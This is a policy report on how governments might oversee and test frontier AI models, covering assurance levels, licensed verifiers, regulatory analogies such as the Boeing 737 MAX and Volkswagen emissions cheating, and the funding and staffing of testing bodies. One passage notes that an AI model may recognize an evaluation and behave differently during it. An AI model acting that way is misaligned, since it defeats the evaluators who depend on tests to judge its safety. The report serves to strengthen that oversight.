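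Oversight is cheaper if the government doesn't build models, but nobody knows how much the most thorough oversight would cost. Brundage and colleagues expect their lower two assurance levels to catch honest mistakes more reliably than deliberate deception. Their third level involves several years of continuous oversight, many subcontractors and full access to every model. The fourth aims to rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged that neither the third nor the fourth was feasible yet. A government that wanted this much certainty would first have to pay for years of research.

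A weaker version of the pessimistic argument still holds. A government that spends too little to keep a competent team of testers can't oversee developers, whatever legal powers it has. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, according to ABC News. That doesn't pay for many people who could also work at a frontier developer.

### The case for judging private work

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for a standard of this kind. Philip Zelikow is a historian who directed the 9/11 Commission, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Their co-authors, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny, had both served on the NSCAI, which in 2021 had called for raising non-defense AI research funding to $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026. By 2024, all four saw "no prospect in the foreseeable future" that public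 institutions could match the companies' capital, workforce and institutional knowledge.

Zelikow and colleagues concluded that private companies would have to do most of the work of assessing AI threats, in partnership with governments. They thought it might be wasteful for public institutes to repeat the companies' expensive evaluations. But companies "should not grade their own homework", so the institutes had to be able to judge the quality of the private work rigorously, reach their own view, and explain it in terms that citizens and their representatives could understand. For dangers that companies have no commercial reason to study, such as what a hostile state might build, Zelikow and colleagues wanted governments to do much more, some of it in secret.

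Zelikow and colleagues also wanted evaluators to measure a model's risks, leave elected government to weigh them against the benefits, and keep their distance from regulators. An evaluation could still carry legal weight, because courts often rely on expert analysis when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. They argued that if a public institute found that a model's catastrophic risks far outweighed its uses, the maker would face liability large enough to bankrupt it. This gives bargaining power to an institute that can't forbid anything, but it works slowly, because courts usually rule after the harm. Plaintiffs also can't cite findings that the institute keeps confidential.

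The partnership that Zelikow and colleagues propose creates a conflict of interest that they don't resolve. They say that governments relying on AI developers for defense will have an indirect interest in the developers' profits. Such a government has a reason to go easy on a developer whose model fails a test. Zelikow and colleagues hope to deal with this by attaching public obligations to government support, but it is hard to enforce an obligation against a supplier the state can't replace.

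Their minimum is also a little too low. Reading a company's results carefully will show whether its conclusions follow from them, but often not whether the results are right. A more reliable standard would require a government to judge the evidence for every frontier model, repeat a sample of each developer's tests, and devise its own tests for the few dangers where it has better data than the company. Even a small sample can be useful, as long as the developer doesn't know in advance which tests the government will repeat.

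### The case for public AI

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (September 2024), Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and former White House official Alex Pascal called for publicly owned and operated data centers and AI models alongside private ones, and for regulating AI companies like public utilities. They blamed decades of outsourcing for weakening the government's abilities, and pointed to the failed launch of the federal health insurance website in 2013. They argued that a staff that built AI for public purposes would also be better at judging what private companies offer.

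The proposal addresses two problems that a partnership does not solve. People who build models keep their contributory expertise, and a state with a working alternative can risk a dispute with a supplier. But a government would get much of the oversight benefit from the staff and a modest amount of computing power, long before it had a competitive model. A state that did compete at the frontier would also have to judge the safety of its own products, and it would be tempted to be lenient, as companies are.

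Glenn Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, published an irritated rebuttal, *A critique of the call for public AI*, a few weeks later. He objected most to the idea that the government could hire leading experts by spending more. He called the hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff" absurd, given what AI companies pay. He wrote that talented people would keep leaving government until it offered competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people. He also thought Sitaraman and Pascal had overlooked a public success. The Department of Energy and the NSF have provided national supercomputers for decades, with contractors running the laboratories and technology companies building the machines.

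Lockwood says he is no expert on AI or policy, but he has a point that building the whole chain from chips to applications would take top specialists in every part of it. A testing body needs far fewer specialists. A small agency can also offer two of his three conditions, mission and workplace culture, without a large budget.

### The case for licensed private verifiers

Hadfield and Freedman would leave most of the testing to private firms. Under their plan, the government decides which outcomes it wants, for example on biological risk or child safety. Independent verification organizations compete for licenses by showing that their methods can check for those outcomes. Developers submit to a licensed verifier, which designs and runs the tests. The government can revoke the license if the verifier loses its independence or its methods go out of date. A bill in Ohio would reward developers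 for taking part. If someone sued over harm from a verified model, the court would presume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

Freedman's organization promotes this model, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Brundage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though they also advocate auditing. They doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the industry, and they don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. Freedman and Brundage and colleagues all draw on finance, where private bodies do much of the checking under public supervision. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority is a private body that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

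The main objection also comes from finance. Enron collapsed in 2001 and the German payments company Wirecard in 2020, both after auditors had approved false accounts for years. Brundage and colleagues see such failures as a warning about auditors who depend on a small number of large clients. Frontier AI has only a handful of potential clients, so a verifier that gave one a failing assessment could lose a large part of its income, and a developer could look for a more lenient verifier. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a public body that audits the auditors.

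All of these safeguards need competent officials. A government can revoke a license because a verifier's methods are out of date only if its staff notice that they are. Licensing reduces the number of tests a government has to run, but its staff still have to be able to judge evidence about the verifiers' work as well as the developers'.

### Boeing and delegated certification

The FAA has let manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf for more than 50 years. The current system, which dates from 2005, was meant to free the agency's engineers for new and safety-critical designs by leaving routine matters to the manufacturer. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing in 2013, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November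 2016.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and another in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, new flight-control software, which took its readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The committee's staff found several cases in which Boeing employees working for the FAA knew important safety information and did not pass it on, because no rule required them to. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of these employees said they had felt undue pressure.

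The FAA had more legal authority over Boeing than any government has over an AI developer, and it employed engineers who understood aircraft, but it used both poorly. Senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts in a dispute over a rudder cable in the MAX. In 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no sound way to work out how many people it needed to supervise delegated work, and that the problems the FAA identified were often paperwork errors. That year Boeing settled a series of enforcement cases for an initial $12 million, after making gross profits of more than $80 billion over about five years.

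The committee's staff called this regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company's interests. The staff worked for the Democratic majority, but the figures on delegation come from the inspector general. Delegation alone does not explain the trouble, though, because American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers were already doing most certification work. The trouble came when the FAA delegated certification of the part of the aircraft that was new. A frontier model is new in most of the ways that matter for safety, so an AI overseer has much less routine work it could safely delegate.

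The US government currently asks for less in AI than the FAA did in aviation. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. According to ABC News, his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

### Resident bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, stations examiners full time at the largest ones. These examiners can ask for records and question staff without waiting for the next quarterly report. A similar arrangement at an AI developer would let officials see models that the company uses internally and never announces.

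The arrangement doesn't guarantee that the examiners notice what matters. In 2012 about 65 of them worked on site at JPMorgan Chase while traders in its London office built up positions in credit derivatives that cost the bank at least $6.2 billion. A Senate subcommittee concluded in March 2013 that the bank had kept information from the examiners, and that the examiners had not followed up when the traders repeatedly broke the bank's own risk limits.

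Supervisors can also notice a problem and fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from the Federal Reserve when it failed on March 10, 2023. The Fed's own review found that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix the weaknesses they had found. An AI testing body that can only advise would be in a worse position, because bank supervisors could require changes.

### Government crash tests

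Car safety is the most encouraging comparison, because a government agency tests the products of a much richer industry without building cars. Under a 1966 law, American manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys cars from dealers to check that they comply, and it can order a recall. Since 1979 it has also published crash-test results that buyers can compare. ABC News notes that the agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls and uses the data to set standards, and contrasts this with how the government tests AI.

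The agency can buy a car without asking the manufacturer, but an AI testing body that wants to examine an unreleased model needs the developer's consent or a law requiring access. AI test results also go out of date sooner than car test results. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can make a model more or less risky after an audit by changing its filters, tools or instructions, even if the model itself stays the same.

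In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted about 480,000 diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Engineers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They had far less money than Volkswagen, but they succeeded because they changed the test conditions. An AI model may also recognize a test, even if nobody programmed it to, so testers need conditions that look like ordinary use. To create those conditions, they need to know how people use the model, and most of that information is in the developer's logs.

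## How to fund a government testing body

CAISSI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Whether either sum is enough depends on what a testing body needs to buy and what each item costs.

### The present budgets

Britain publishes the clearest figures. The British science ministry budgeted £66 million for UK AISI in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). £60 million was worth about $80 million in October 2026, at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

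*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, put the government's backing at £360 million without giving a period. The budgets from 2025/26 to 2029/30 add up to £306 million, so the £360 million probably includes funding for the institute's first two years.

HM Treasury promised UK AISI an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), again without giving a period. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year, or about $134 million, and CAISSI's will be a thirteenth of that. According to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), the same package includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. That money should be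 left out of a comparison of the two testing bodies because it funds related work elsewhere.

The US Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This is a ceiling, so NIST could spend less. But CAISI can get help from specialists whose salaries other agencies pay, such as the nuclear weapons experts at the Department of Energy, so its allocation understates what the government as a whole can do.

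The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's AI law for general-purpose models. Its budget is hard to isolate because it is part of the European Commission. The Commission provided about €46.5 million when it set up the office in 2024, and the office had more than 125 staff by 2025. Many of them work on research funding and industrial policy, so the budget per employee is a poor guide to spending on testing. A 2025 tender is a better guide. In it, the Commission offered €9.08 million for outside help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models, which is about as much as CAISSI's yearly allocation.

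### What $10 million buys

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000. CAISSI's whole allocation would cover a year of AI use for about 17 such researchers.

OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so its real cost is probably much lower. But a government that buys AI like any other customer does pay them, unless it negotiates a discount. Testers may need less AI than developers do, but they still need some, because testing an AI agent may involve thousands of long runs, and somebody has to read the results.

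Salaries are easier to estimate. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, gives a pay range of £65,000 to £145,000. An employee in the middle of the scale earns about £110,000, of which £61,620 is base salary. The institute also pays about £18,000 into a pension (28.97% of base salary) and roughly £16,000 in payroll tax, which brings the total to about £144,000, or $193,000. Including an office, equipment, travel and security vetting, $250,000 per person is a reasonable round figure. At that rate, $10 million pays for 40 people for a year, with no money left for computing.

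### A sample annual budget

The budget below covers the three middle levels of capacity: judging a developer's evidence, repeating its tests and devising new ones. Each level includes the work of the one before it. The estimates rest on these assumptions, which apply to all three:

- Six developers each release four significant models a year, which makes 24 models.
- An employee costs $250,000 a year and works 44 weeks.
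- Developers give the testers access, but the government pays list prices for the AI it uses.
- The body rents its offices and computing, and the first-year cost of setting it up is extra.

**Judging the evidence.** Four people spend four weeks reviewing each model, which requires about nine full-time reviewers in total. Another nine people follow new research, look into incidents and answer questions from the rest of the government. Six managers, lawyers and support staff bring the total to 24. Each of the 18 technical staff uses $60,000 of AI a year, a tenth as much as OpenAI's median researcher. Outside experts cost $1 million, and secure rooms and storage for the developers' confidential documents cost another $1 million.

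**Repeating the tests.** The body picks the 12 most important models and assigns five people to each for three months, which adds 18 staff. It also needs 14 engineers to maintain the test software and 14 more support staff. This brings the total to 70, of whom 50 are technical. They each use a quarter as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher. Running the tests costs another $500,000 per model. That would pay for about 3,000 runs at $168 each, the median cost UK AISI reported in December 2026 for its hardest cyber test with GPT-6.2 Astra. The budget also includes $3 million for outside experts, $4 million for secure facilities and $2 million for grants.

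**Devising new tests.** Five more teams of ten write tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and ways around a model's safeguards. This brings the technical staff to 100, close to the "over a hundred" experts that Britain's AI minister credited to UK AISI (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). There are also 40 support staff. Each technical employee uses half as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, and test runs cost $1 million per model. The budget for outside experts covers $3 million of consulting and three trials a year at $3 million each, in which volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. Secure facilities cost $12 million because some of the work is classified.

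Another $10 million at this level goes to grants. UK AISI's Challenge Fund pays up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so $10 million would fund at least 37 projects. UK AISI says its grant funding totals more than £15 million.

| Cost line, $ million a year | Judging the evidence | Repeating the tests | Devising new tests |
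|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6.0 | 17.5 | 35 |
| AI used by staff | 1.1 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Test runs | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Outside experts and trials | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Secure facilities | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Grants | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 9.1 | 40 | 111 |

The amounts for experts, facilities and grants are guesses, and a real agency's spending could easily differ by half on any of them. Staff costs depend heavily on pay. If an American body had to spend $400,000 per employee, the totals would rise to about $13 million, $51 million and $132 million. AI use affects the totals even more. If technical staff used as much as OpenAI's median researcher, at $250,000 per employee, the totals would be about $19 million, $63 million and $141 million.

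On these assumptions, CAISSI has about enough money to judge the evidence for every major model if it can hire at British salaries. But it also runs its own tests, so it probably covers fewer models than the sample budget allows for, or covers them less thoroughly.

UK AISI already devises new tests with about $80 million a year, well below the $111 million in the table. AI use and test runs may account for the difference, because without them the table's total falls to $69 million. The institute can use government supercomputers that its own budget doesn't pay for, and it may get some AI free or at a discount.

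More developers would raise some of these costs more than others. Judging evidence takes about the same effort for each model, so twice as many models need about twice as many reviewers. A new biology test is expensive to design but can be used on any number of models. Several governments could therefore save money by sharing tests, though each would still need people who understood them.

### Yearly appropriations and multi-year budgets

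Congress usually funds American agencies one year at a time. This gives Congress regular control, but makes it hard for an agency to promise a researcher a three-year project or sign a long lease on computing. If Congress has not passed funding by the start of the fiscal year, agencies either continue at the old funding level or close. The shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days, long enough that a body that tests models before release could miss a release altogether.

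Yearly funding also affects independence, because an agency that publishes a finding politicians dislike may have to ask them for money a few months later. CAISSI is especially exposed because it depends on both Congress and the executive branch. ABC News reports that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. A secure budget would not have prevented either departure.

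Britain's four-year plan makes it easier to hire and to start long projects, but it doesn't guarantee the funding. DSIT reserved the right to move money between years and away from programs that deliver less than expected, and called its figures a guide. The plan also cut UK AISI's budget by 9% in its first year and then held it flat, so with inflation at 2% the last year's £60 million would buy about 6% less than the first year's. A year later the government added £120 million, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. A multi-year budget protects a testing body best if it sets a minimum and allows additions like this one.

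### Fees charged to developers

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. In fiscal 2026 the fee for a full application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. The most expensive sample budget, divided across 24 models, comes to about the same amount, $4.6 million per model. A frontier developer could easily afford this, since OpenAI's March 2026 funding round was more than 26,000 times the FDA fee.

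Fees made American drug reviews faster. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers, and in return it accepted target dates for its decisions. The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had dropped from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000.

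The target dates may have made some decisions worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the estimate is very uncertain, and FDA staff disputed the underlying data. The overall rate of safety withdrawals rose only slightly, from 3.1% of drugs approved in the eight years before the law to 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. If the fees did harm safety, the deadlines that came with them are the most likely cause, and a government could charge AI developers fees without accepting the same deadlines.

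The fees also influenced what the FDA worked on. Until 2002 the agency could not spend them on monitoring drugs after approval, so the work that companies wanted grew fastest. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. The FDA depends on those talks succeeding because the fees supply roughly two-thirds of its drug review budget.

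AI has far fewer companies than the drug industry, so a testing body they fund is at greater risk of depending on any one of them. If six AI developers shared the cost equally, each would provide 17%. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the American savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone provided 12 to 15% of its revenue. Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Senate investigators found that the agency had identified serious problems at the bank for years but had done little to make it fix them, and Congress then abolished the agency.

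Nuclear licensing avoids part of this problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress decides how much it may spend, so a company can't negotiate a smaller budget for its regulator. In recent years the commission has charged a little over $300 an hour for reviews, which is hardest on small companies with unfamiliar designs. In 2024 Congress ordered a lower rate for advanced reactor applicants.

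A charge on AI developers should probably depend on their size, since an hourly fee would rise whenever testers found something worth investigating further. Revenue or computing power would be a better measure of size for this purpose than profit. The EU charges very large online platforms a supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income, and a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. Several frontier developers lose money, so a similar fee could raise nothing from the companies that need the most testing.

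Fees also require legal authority. While testing is voluntary, a developer can avoid a fee by declining the test, and charging would penalize the companies that cooperate. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI could rely on fees until its legislature made testing mandatory.

### Free models and credits

Developers can also contribute in kind. UK AISI depends on them for access to models before release. It is fine for this access to be free, because a company that wants a government to trust its product should supply the product for testing. Free AI for a public body's other work is more of a problem.

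Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for instance, will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The lab will look for biological threats and won't oversee the two companies, so the conflict of interest is limited. But if UK AISI had the same arrangement, two companies it tests would supply up to two-thirds of its resources. If the government values the credits at list prices, they would cost the companies much less than £200 million, because serving a model costs less than its price.

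Credits are also less useful than cash because they usually work only with the issuing company's models, and the company can let them expire. Testers who use a developer's hosted model to write their tests may also reveal what they plan to test, since the developer can see what passes through its servers unless a contract or technical barrier prevents it.

A testing body should therefore have enough money to buy the AI it uses every day from several companies, or to run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers. In the sample budget for devising new tests, this costs $30 million a year. A body with a smaller budget could accept credits for work unrelated to the donor, as long as it published the amounts and could keep working if the credits stopped.

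### The House bill and OpenAI's proposal

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on June 25, 2026 for a bill that would put CAISSI into law. The bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. That is twice the center's current allocation and about half the amount in the sample budget for repeating developers' tests.

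Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient" for everything the bill asks of the center, according to Roll Call. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher amount but wanted to settle it later to avoid endangering the bill. With $100 million a year, the center could do most of the work listed in the most expensive column of the sample budget.

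The bill still had to reach the House floor after the committee finished with it, and the center's allocation had not changed by November. Obernolte was also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a draft that would combine a legal basis for the center with limits on state AI laws. Those limits are far more controversial than the center, so including them could delay its funding.

A law would make CAISSI harder to abolish or redesign. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Written Submission for the Record* (2026) argues that federal AI testing relies too much on White House coordination, which can change when White House leaders or priorities do. The foundation also wants Congress to separate testing from enforcement and give companies a way to correct mistakes. Even with a law, CAISSI would need an appropriation every year.

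Developers have also asked for a permanent center. In October 2024, more than 60 companies and organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, urged Congress to write the center's predecessor into law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and asks for "sufficient funding", without naming a sum. It also calls for faster hiring, competitive pay, classified computing and the power to give grants to outside testers. OpenAI has an interest in the result because it also wants the federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks.

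OpenAI's plan would require the most capable models to go through a government evaluation before release, once the center had the staff and equipment for it. The center could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed its legal deadline for lack of people or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty". By contrast, a drug cannot go on the market just because the FDA missed its target date for reviewing it.

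The deadline protects developers from a slow agency, which is a fair concern when a few months can decide who leads the market. But it would also let Congress weaken mandatory testing simply by underfunding the center, and a developer with a risky model would gain from the delay. A better rule would let the center extend the deadline when its early results suggest a serious danger, and guarantee it enough money to test the expected number of models on time.

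## How to hire and keep technical staff

Staff are a testing body's largest cost, but money for salaries helps only if qualified people take the jobs. Most people who understand frontier models well already work for the companies that build them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, concluded that expertise in advanced AI "remains concentrated in a handful of companies" and that the government "is playing catch-up".

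### The skills a testing body needs

Running evaluations is mostly software engineering. The staff build a realistic setting for the model, give it the tools an attacker or a scientist would have, and run the test many times. They also read enough of the results to notice when a broken tool caused a low score.

Machine-learning researchers devise new tests and work out how training produced a model's behavior. On UK AISI's misuse team, which tries to get past the safeguards of frontier models, research scientists choose the questions and design the experiments, and research engineers build the systems that run them at scale. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 job advertisement, lists hands-on research with large language models and papers at leading conferences among the things the team looks for.

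Other specialists judge how dangerous a model's answers are. A biologist can tell whether its advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus or only repeats a textbook. Security experts make the same judgment about cyberattacks, and nuclear scientists use classified information to make it in their field. Lawyers write the access agreements with developers and work out what the agency may do with a bad result.

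Nobody publishes a count of these people. Apart from UK AISI's technical staff of more than 100, the numbers below are estimates, accurate to within about a factor of ten.

| Skill | In the US and British governments | In the leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations | 100 or more at UK AISI, a few dozen at CAISSI | Hundreds |
| Machine-learning research on frontier models | Tens | Thousands |
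| Biology and chemistry | Thousands, in health and defense laboratories | Tens |
| Cybersecurity | Thousands, mostly in intelligence and the military | Hundreds |
| Nuclear weapons science | Thousands, in weapons laboratories | Almost none |
| Law | Thousands | Hundreds |

Governments have plenty of scientists and lawyers they could lend to a testing body for a few months. They are short of machine-learning researchers, and even shorter of people with expertise in two of these fields, such as a virologist who can tell that a model did badly because of a clumsy prompt.

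### Pay in government and at the developers

UK AISI's five technical pay bands are the same as in an earlier advertisement, *Research Scientist*, so inflation has lowered their real value. Much of this pay is a "technical allowance" on top of the normal civil service salary. At the highest level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The top band stops just below £150,000, perhaps because British departments long needed approval from Treasury ministers to appoint someone at that salary.

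| Employer | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, lowest technical band | £65,000 to £75,000 (about $87,000 to $100,000) |
| UK AISI, highest technical band | £145,000 (about $194,000) |
| US federal government, ceiling for most staff in 2026 | $197,200 |
| US federal government, "critical pay" for exceptional posts | Up to $253,100, or more if the president approves |
| Anthropic, many research posts advertised in early 2026 | $350,000 to $500,000, plus shares |
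| OpenAI, average share award in 2025 | About $1.5 million, on top of salary |

The OpenAI figure, which the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025, is an average, so a few very large awards may have raised it well above what a typical employee received. The most sought-after researchers get far more. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one 24-year-old about $250 million over four years, more than six times CAISSI's allocation for each of those years.

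No government will match the shares that AI companies give their staff, but some could afford to match the salaries. Raising the pay of 50 senior researchers from UK AISI's top band to the middle of Anthropic's advertised range would cost about $11.5 million a year. That is more than CAISSI's allocation but only about a seventh of UK AISI's budget. Britain's limit on salaries is therefore partly a political choice.

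### Special pay and faster hiring

The simplest remedy is to exempt a testing body from the normal rules on pay and recruitment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is an encouraging example. About a third of its staff left between 1998 and 2000, according to the Government Accountability Office. In 2002 Congress let it pay on a higher scale, as bank regulators did, and turnover fell. A weak market for finance lawyers probably also helped.

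Exemptions from standard government pay rules can take years to put into practice. In 2014 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security create its own pay system for cybersecurity experts, but the department did not launch it until November 2021. If an AI testing body had to wait seven years to hire on such terms, developers would release several generations of models in the meantime.

Candidates also care about how quickly they are hired. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The US government takes about 100 days on average to hire someone.

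British law normally requires an open competition for civil service jobs. In 2024 UK AISI asked the Civil Service Commission, which enforces that rule, for a faster route. The commission devised "class approvals", which let the institute fill a small number of specialist posts without a competition. In return, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioral interviews and report on how it used the approvals. It met the conditions, and the commission raised the number of posts. The main danger of skipping competition is that officials hire their friends, so the commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. The faster route doesn't seem to have made the institute's checks less thorough, since applicants to its misuse team may still go through six stages.

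American agencies can also hire AI specialists directly, under an authority from December 2023. But new federal employees serve a probation of one or two years, during which an agency can easily dismiss them. In February 2025 the Trump administration prepared mass dismissals of probationary employees. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that this group included most of the US AI Safety Institute's staff, because the institute was so new. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* says the administration then clarified that it was not ordering agencies to dismiss these employees, and the threat to the institute passed. Staff at any new testing body will be just as easy to dismiss right after it finishes hiring, unless the law protects them sooner.

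Nationality rules can exclude more candidates than pay does. The UK's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. American agencies can rarely give non-citizens permanent posts. The think tank MacroPolo found that only 37% of the leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had earned their first degree there. Some of the others have since become citizens, but the rule still excludes a large part of the field.

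### Fixed terms

DARPA usually keeps its program managers for three to five years. Fixed terms bring in people with recent experience and make the loss of income easier to accept because it is temporary.

Fixed-term appointments must be long enough for staff to be useful after they learn the job. If a new tester takes six months to become fully productive, a team of 100 on two-year terms has to replace 50 people a year and spends a quarter of its working time learning. With four-year terms, it replaces 25 people a year and spends an eighth of its time learning.

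Posts with both short terms and low pay are the least attractive. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year post that required eligibility for a high level of security clearance. The salary was £45,505 to £51,465, well below the bottom of UK AISI's scale.

People on fixed terms also have to think about their next job from the start. The Trump administration's Tech Force, announced in December 2025, offers about 1,000 technologists two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Partner companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have agreed to consider them for jobs afterward. That may help with recruitment, but it would be a bad arrangement for anyone who tests those companies' models.

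### Secondments from companies

A company can lend an employee to the government and keep paying their salary. The government then pays little or nothing for someone who knows how developers currently train and test models.

An employee on loan to the government from an AI company has a reason to avoid embarrassing that company, which will decide their next promotion when they return. The Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the FAA were in a similar position. Rival developers also have reason to object to sharing unreleased models with a team that includes a competitor's employee.

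Seconding staff from banks, security firms and other companies that don't build frontier models is safer than seconding them from AI developers. A developer's employee could still teach courses or improve general testing software, as long as they had no access to other companies' data and no part in judging their own employer.

### University appointments

Professors can work for a testing body part time or on leave. Both of UK AISI's research directors so far, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield, came from the University of Oxford. A professor with a permanent post to return to has less need to please a future employer in industry.

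In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to the government for up to four years. The National Science Foundation has used it for decades. Its inspector general found in 2013 that a borrowed scientist cost about $36,000 a year more than a regular employee, partly because the agency had to match university pay.

Academics can have conflicts of interest too. Many depend on grants or computing credits from AI companies, and a nonprofit's donors may have a stake in the result. Jason Matheny, who had founded a research center at Georgetown University, used a little-known law to bring outside staff into the Biden White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The staff then promoted policies that Anthropic supported, and they and Matheny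 had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in the company. This doesn't show that anyone acted improperly, since the staff may have held those views already. But a government that borrows people should publish who pays them and who funds their employer.

### Contractors

Contractors can start quickly, and an agency can stop paying them when the work ends. They suit tasks with a clear result, such as building a test network or recruiting volunteers for a laboratory trial.

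Contractors are less suitable for judging whether a model is safe. The few specialist firms often also work for developers, and may not want to offend these larger customers. When a contract ends, the firm's staff take most of what they learned with them. An agency that relies on contractors for too long may have nobody left who can judge the quality of their work.

### Training schemes

The NSCAI wanted the government to train its own experts. It proposed a Digital Service Academy, a university whose students would pay no tuition and would owe the government five years of work. It also proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps of civilians who would work for the government at least 38 days a year, but Congress created neither the academy nor the corps.

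An academy would be most useful for training engineers and for teaching officials to understand technical evidence. It is a slow way to get researchers, because a student who started in 2027 would graduate in 2031 and still have no experience with frontier models. The reserve could start sooner, but many of its best candidates would work for developers the rest of the year.

A government that funds training also needs to have jobs for the graduates. The CyberCorps program has paid for cybersecurity degrees since 2000 in return for government service. During the federal hiring freeze of 2025, many graduates could not find government posts, and under the program's rules the funding becomes a loan if a graduate does not complete the required service. A government that does not provide the jobs it trained people for will find it harder to recruit the next class.

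### UK AISI: what attracted researchers and who stayed

UK AISI recruited well from the beginning. Its leaders have included Jade Leung, who had run the governance team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved because coordination was important and under-resourced. He added that people often asked about his move because they were considering a similar one.

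The AI Security Institute offers researchers several things that a university can't. They test models before release, use government supercomputers, publish much of their work, and brief officials who advise the prime minister. On its *About* page, the institute promises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. Researchers can also choose projects without pressure to ship a product, which not every company offers.

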